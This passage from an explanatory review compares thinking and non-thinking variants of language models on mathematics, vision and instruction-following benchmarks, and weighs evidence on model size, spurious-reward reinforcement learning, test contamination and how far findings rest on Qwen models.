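Alibaba also lists scores for other companies' models with more and less reasoning, partly from its own tests and partly from those companies' reports. For the largest models, the change with more reasoning was:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-VL-235B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathVision | +8.1 | +7.3 | +25.1 | +6.6 |
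| MathVista | +0.9 | +5.0 | +30.4 | +1.0 |
| RealWorldQA | +2.1 | +2.0 | +5.5 | +1.4 |
| OCRBench | −4.5 | −0.6 | +2.3 | +1.4 |

All four improved on mathematics, but only Qwen3-VL got much worse at reading text. The decline is therefore more likely to come from how Alibaba trained its Thinking variants than from reasoning itself. The cause may be the emphasis on science and mathematics in their first training examples, but no experiment in the report tests this.

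GPT-5's large gains depend heavily on the setting used for comparison. With minimal reasoning, it scored only 50.9% on MathVista, while Claude scored 74.5% with thinking off. Gemini's lower setting still allowed 128 thinking tokens. Because these baselines differ, the gains don't fairly rank how well each company's reasoning training works.

#### Releases from 2026

JetBrains's Mellum 2 provides a matched pair outside these families, with the Thinking variant about 17 points ahead on AIME after reinforcement learning.

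Other reports are less useful. *Ministral 3* (2026) covers Instruct and Reasoning versions of Mistral's small models, but it evaluates the two versions on different tests and compares each only with other companies' models of the same type. The Reasoning models score 89.8% (14B), 86.0% (8B) and 77.5% (3B) on AIME 2024, but the paper gives no Instruct scores for that test. It labels the scores pass@16, which normally means the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, but its stated aim of reducing variance better fits an average over 16 attempts. It is therefore unclear which of the two the scores measure.

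*DeepSeek-V4* compares Non-Think, High and Max at two model sizes, but its scores also reflect the modes' different context windows.

#### Chat versions that already reason

The gap also depends on how the chat version answers on its own. In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, turning thinking on raises Qwen3-14B from 23.3% to 70.4% on AIME 2025. Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct, a later and much larger model, scores 74.7% on the same test without a separate thinking mode, which leaves a reasoning-tuned version much less to add. Alibaba reports 46.6% for DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025 version) and 33.9% for Claude Opus 4 with thinking off.

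*Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models from several companies keep writing out inferences after the user turns thinking off or down to a minimum. They do this least on yes-or-no questions and most on open-ended ones. In these tests, Gemini always included additional text with its answer. A small performance gap between a model's two modes can therefore mean that the model reasons in both, rather than that reasoning doesn't help.

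### Does the lead shrink as models grow?

Nyandwi and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL pairs of four sizes on 300 MathVista questions. The Thinking variant's lead fell from 18.3 points at 2B to 1.7 at 32B:

| Size | Thinking | Instruct | Lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2B | 72.0% | 53.7% | +18.3 |
| 4B | 71.7% | 74.0% | −2.3 |
| 8B | 77.0% | 71.0% | +6.0 |
| 32B | 83.3% | 81.7% | +1.7 |

The lead does not shrink steadily. At 32B it is five questions out of 300, or about 1.7 points, and the margin of error on each difference is around 6 or 7 points. Only the 2B difference is clearly different from zero. The output caps also differed. For the 8B pair, they were 40,960 tokens for Thinking and 16,384 for Instruct.

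In Alibaba's own MathVista scores, the lead declines more smoothly, from 12.3 points at 2B to 0.9 at 235B, so it probably does shrink with model size on this benchmark. Larger models may benefit less from reasoning, or the larger Instruct models may make so few errors that an equally effective method gains fewer points.

To separate the two, one can calculate what share of the Instruct variant's errors the Thinking variant removes:

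share removed = (Thinking score − Instruct score) / (100 − Instruct score)

| Share of errors removed, from Alibaba's scores | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathVista | 32% | 22% | 18% | 13% | 6% |
| MathVision | 21% | 17% | 19% | 19% | 24% |

On MathVision, the harder test, the share hardly changes with size, so larger models don't seem to need reasoning less in general. On MathVista the share falls with size, even after allowing for the smaller number of errors. The remaining problems are probably ones that longer reasoning can't fix, such as misread images or faulty answer keys. Reasoning training therefore probably can't raise MathVista scores much further, although they are well below 100%.

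Habits such as self-correction remain common in larger Thinking models. The 2B Thinking model corrected itself in 64.0% of its responses and the 32B model in 61.3%, compared with 4.7% and 11.3% for the Instruct models. But self-correction was a weaker sign of a right answer at 32B, with a lift of 5.9 points compared with 30.0 at 2B. Larger models make fewer mistakes on these questions, so they have fewer to correct.

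Nyandwi and colleagues also compared text models on MATH-500, with a cap of 16,384 tokens. The thinking model led by 32 points at the smallest size and by 14 points at 14B. The thinking models belong to Qwen3 and the chat models to the older Qwen2.5, so these are not matched pairs, and some of the lead comes from the newer generation of models.

Comparing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B doesn't isolate the effect of size, even when thinking is switched on and off within each model, because the two models were also trained differently. Adhinarta and colleagues note that only the smaller one learned its thinking and non-thinking modes by distillation.

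### One reward, several base models

Researchers can test how much the gains depend on the base model by keeping the reinforcement-learning recipe fixed and changing the model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) does this with open base models from several developers. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested rewards that should have taught the models nothing useful, including random rewards, rewards for format alone and rewards for wrong answers.

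Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on correct answers, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey paper. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition held after Alibaba released the model.

A 20-point gain for Qwen on MATH-500 may therefore show very little about the reward used in training. A control run with random rewards or a test on another model family would reveal this.

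#### Why clipping might matter

A random reward doesn't depend on the quality of an answer, so each answer's advantage is zero on average. Over many attempts, the increases and decreases in the probabilities of its tokens should cancel out.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with a probability of 0.9 can't fall below 0.72 in one update, but it can rise all the way to 1 without reaching the limit. Random updates can therefore make a common choice slightly more common. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons in the style of program code, which tends to go with right answers. A model without a useful habit of this kind would gain nothing.

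#### The contamination explanation and the replies

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that Qwen2.5-Math had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark whose problems were not in the training data, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

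Memorization alone doesn't explain how a random reward could help. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training with such a reward switches the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers. That would fit the clipping account if the stored answer were already the model's most likely response to a familiar problem.

Formatting probably contributes too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* notes that the base model's starting score is likely too low, because the test prompts don't match the text it saw in training. Alibaba's official chat template makes the score much worse. Training with almost any reward could recover some of this loss. The same study found only marginal gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already learned the format. Its Llama model was also instruction-tuned, so part of the difference between Qwen and Llama in that experiment may come from comparing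 a base model with a chat model.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both main explanations. According to the survey's summary, it finds that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. It attributes the gains to the model's strength. When most of a model's attempts are right, a random reward goes to a wrong one less often and does less damage.

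The paper also argues that its training problems don't appear among the sources Alibaba lists for Qwen2.5-Math. But the evidence about MATH-500 concerns the test problems, so this argument doesn't address it. A list of named datasets also can't rule out copies in the web pages used for pretraining.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (October 2026) tests the explanation based on strength more directly. It compares two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of the main pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, and one from 5 billion tokens into the next stage. Both are trained on the same saved responses with the same random rewards, but the results differ. The number of wrong answers that happen to earn a reward is the same for both, so it can't explain the difference. What the model learned before reinforcement learning must matter in some other way, and a small amount of additional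 training is enough to change it.

The debate isn't settled, because the studies use different prompts, clipping rules and models. The explanations are also compatible, since Qwen may have gained from memorized problems, a helpful habit and learning an unfamiliar format. The dispute matters less for Olmo 3, where random rewards brought no gain.

### Which findings rest on Qwen?

The clearest test of a pattern in a second family comes from research on following instructions. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) used Qwen3 results to sort instructions into those that benefit from thinking, which it calls planning constraints, and those that suffer, which it calls precision constraints. It then applied the same categories to Tencent's Hunyuan models:

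| Change with thinking on, in points | Planning | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | +20.1 | −9.6 |
| Hunyuan-4B | +16.0 | −5.3 |
| Hunyuan-7B | +10.6 | −9.2 |
| Hunyuan-A13B | +16.1 | −7.4 |

The researchers chose the categories to fit the Qwen3 pattern, so that pattern was partly guaranteed. All four models show the same split in the Hunyuan results, which the categories were not chosen to fit.

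Several other findings repeat across families. Qwen, DeepSeek, Olmo 3 and Mellum 2 all show gains on competition mathematics. Nyandwi and colleagues found more self-correction, hypothesis testing and expressed doubt in all seven families they studied. The gains also depend on the task in more than one family. In *AgentWebBench* (2026), which tests Qwen3 and DeepSeek models, thinking raised one system's web-search score from 12.3% to 33.4% but made little difference to long research reports.

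The evidence is narrower for the following claims:

| Finding | Main evidence | Evidence from other families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable | Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | A few Llama models, with varied results |
| A tight output cap reverses the benefit of thinking | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Phi-4 on basic arithmetic |
| Long reasoning makes a model lose track of the image | Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL | Limited |
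| Thinking variants are slower to notice a changed image | Two Qwen3-VL pairs | One Kimi-VL pair, within the margin of error |
| Thinking variants read text in images less well | Qwen3-VL | Little or no loss in Gemini, GPT-5 and Claude |

The finding about output caps is the least likely to be specific to Qwen, because any model that reaches the cap before answering will lose accuracy.

Many differently named models are built on Qwen, so the evidence may be less varied than it looks. Vision-R1, Revisual-R1, OVR and VL-Rethinker come from different research groups, but all four started as Qwen2.5-VL-7B. DeepScaleR and Light-R1 started as DeepSeek's distilled models, which themselves started as Qwen models. Agreement among these models shows that a result holds across training recipes, but they all inherit what Qwen learned in pretraining, including any test problems it memorized.
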